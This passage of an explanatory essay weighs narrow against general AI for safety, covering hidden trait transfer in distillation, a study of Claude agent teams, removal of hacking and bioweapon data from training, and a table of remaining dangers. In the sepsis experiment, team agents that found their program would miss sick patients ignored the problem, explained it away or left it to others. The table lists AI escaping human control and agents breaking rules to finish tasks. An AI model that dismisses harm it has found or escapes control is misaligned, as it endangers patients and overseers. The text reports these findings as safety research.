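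This happened only when the teacher and student started from the same model or closely related ones. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two networks start with the same parameters, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output on any data also tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and so moves the student towards the teacher's other traits. The proof doesn't apply to networks that start from different parameters.

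Ordinary distillation from a large model into a small one is therefore probably safe from this hidden effect, because the two start from different parameters. The risk is greater when a company uses one fine-tuned version of a model to write training data for another version. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that the transfer depends on a few revealing tokens, and that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But a student of any size can learn bad habits that are visible in its teacher's answers.

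### Teams of bounded agents

Drexler hoped that dividing work among bounded services would make AI easier to control. But the whole system might do harm even if every service does its own job properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested this possibility with Claude models.

In one experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

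Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while the $1,000 budget would pay for treating only 14 people, leaving at least half the cases untreated.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't contact each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

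A second experiment suggests that capability alone doesn't explain the gaps. Agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't safely predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another job.

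#### Why the teams did worse

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did find that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent instead of trying to fix it.

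The researchers estimated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after they allowed for these differences:

| Differences allowed for | Single agent's remaining advantage in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Only the model used | 24.1 points |
| Whether any agent tested the whole program | 18.4 points |
| Also whether any agent found that it would harm patients | 16.8 points |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

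Together the three differences account for 84% of the gap. More than half of the gap disappears in the last step, so the main problem seems to have been what agents did after they found the harm. Each difference's exact share depends on the order of the steps. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each program had performed, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The explanation works less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

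Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably, including having agents review each other's work, asking them to focus on safety in those reviews, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. The most successful remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the finished program and able to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents with every model.

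The safety lead weakens the case for narrow services. A useful lead must understand how all the parts affect patients and have the power to intervene in any of them, so it needs more breadth and authority than the agents it supervises. In Drexler's insurer, a person could fill this role. If the work is too fast or complicated for a person, the insurer may have to choose between a system that nobody fully supervises and a general agent that supervises the rest.

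The agents in these teams were general-purpose models with bounded jobs, and they sometimes noticed problems outside their own part. A truly narrow service usually couldn't do this. The insurer's bill reader, for example, would be unable to recognise that the company was treating its customers unfairly. Narrow systems wouldn't make excuses, but replacing the agents with them would remove eight chances to raise the alarm.

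### Removing a dangerous ability

Developers might keep a general model but leave out its most dangerous abilities. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

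Moonshot tested the result on its ability to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Without the removal, its score would have risen by 57.2 points over its predecessor's, and the removal prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. If the model's success on one flaw were independent of its success on another, an attacker with two flaws to try would succeed with at least one of them 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the unfiltered version. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model.

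The released model seems to have lost little useful ability. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and above GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3, according to the company's Kimi website. These scores rule out a disastrous loss of coding ability, but measuring a smaller loss would require coding scores for the unfiltered version.

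Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 much further, so the removal probably left in place whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. The further training covered hundreds of fields, including programming. Much of the improvement in hacking may have come from better programming and more persistence, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Filtering has worked better for knowledge of dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

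The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models whose knowledge had instead been suppressed after training withstood far less. This is encouraging for open-weight models, whose users can train them however they like. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so a group with more text and computing power might get further.

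The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An agent that can search the internet might find what its training left out. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which this experiment didn't test. The finding about unrelated abilities also doesn't apply to vaccine research, which may require some of the knowledge that the filter removed.

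Biology and hacking probably differ because much dangerous biology consists of specific facts found in relatively few documents, while hacking depends more on general skill with computers. A developer can therefore leave out the dangerous biology with little loss to most customers, but would have to give up much of the most profitable use of AI to be confident of leaving out hacking. In pruning experiments, Michaud and colleagues likewise found skills too entangled to remove cleanly.

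### Which dangers remain

How much safety narrowness buys depends on whether it lies in the system's abilities or only in its job:

| Danger | Narrow system | Specialized model made from a general one |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Removed, unless many systems together act like a general agent | Reduced if training or limited access really restricts what it can do |
| An agent breaks rules to finish a task | Mostly removed, except within its own field | Reduced by limits on access |
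| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Removed | Remains |
| Bounded parts neglect the safety of the whole | Remains | Remains |
| People misuse it within its field | Remains | Remains |
| A few companies gain too much power | Reduced if AI replaces fewer workers | Remains if they all depend on the same few general models |

The first row matters most to Aguirre and MIRI, and narrow systems have their clearest advantage there. Someone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone may reasonably accept a large economic cost to prevent it, even if biological misuse and badly supervised software remain. People who consider loss of control unlikely would see much less reason to give up general models, and might prefer to restrict dangerous abilities and access directly.

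The legal models from Harvey and Thomson Reuters belong in the right-hand column, as do nearly all the other successful specialized language models. Companies can make good money from them, but much of the safety argument for narrow AI doesn't apply to them. It applies best to systems such as AlphaFold, the hurricane model and ad ranking, which do valuable work but can't do much else.
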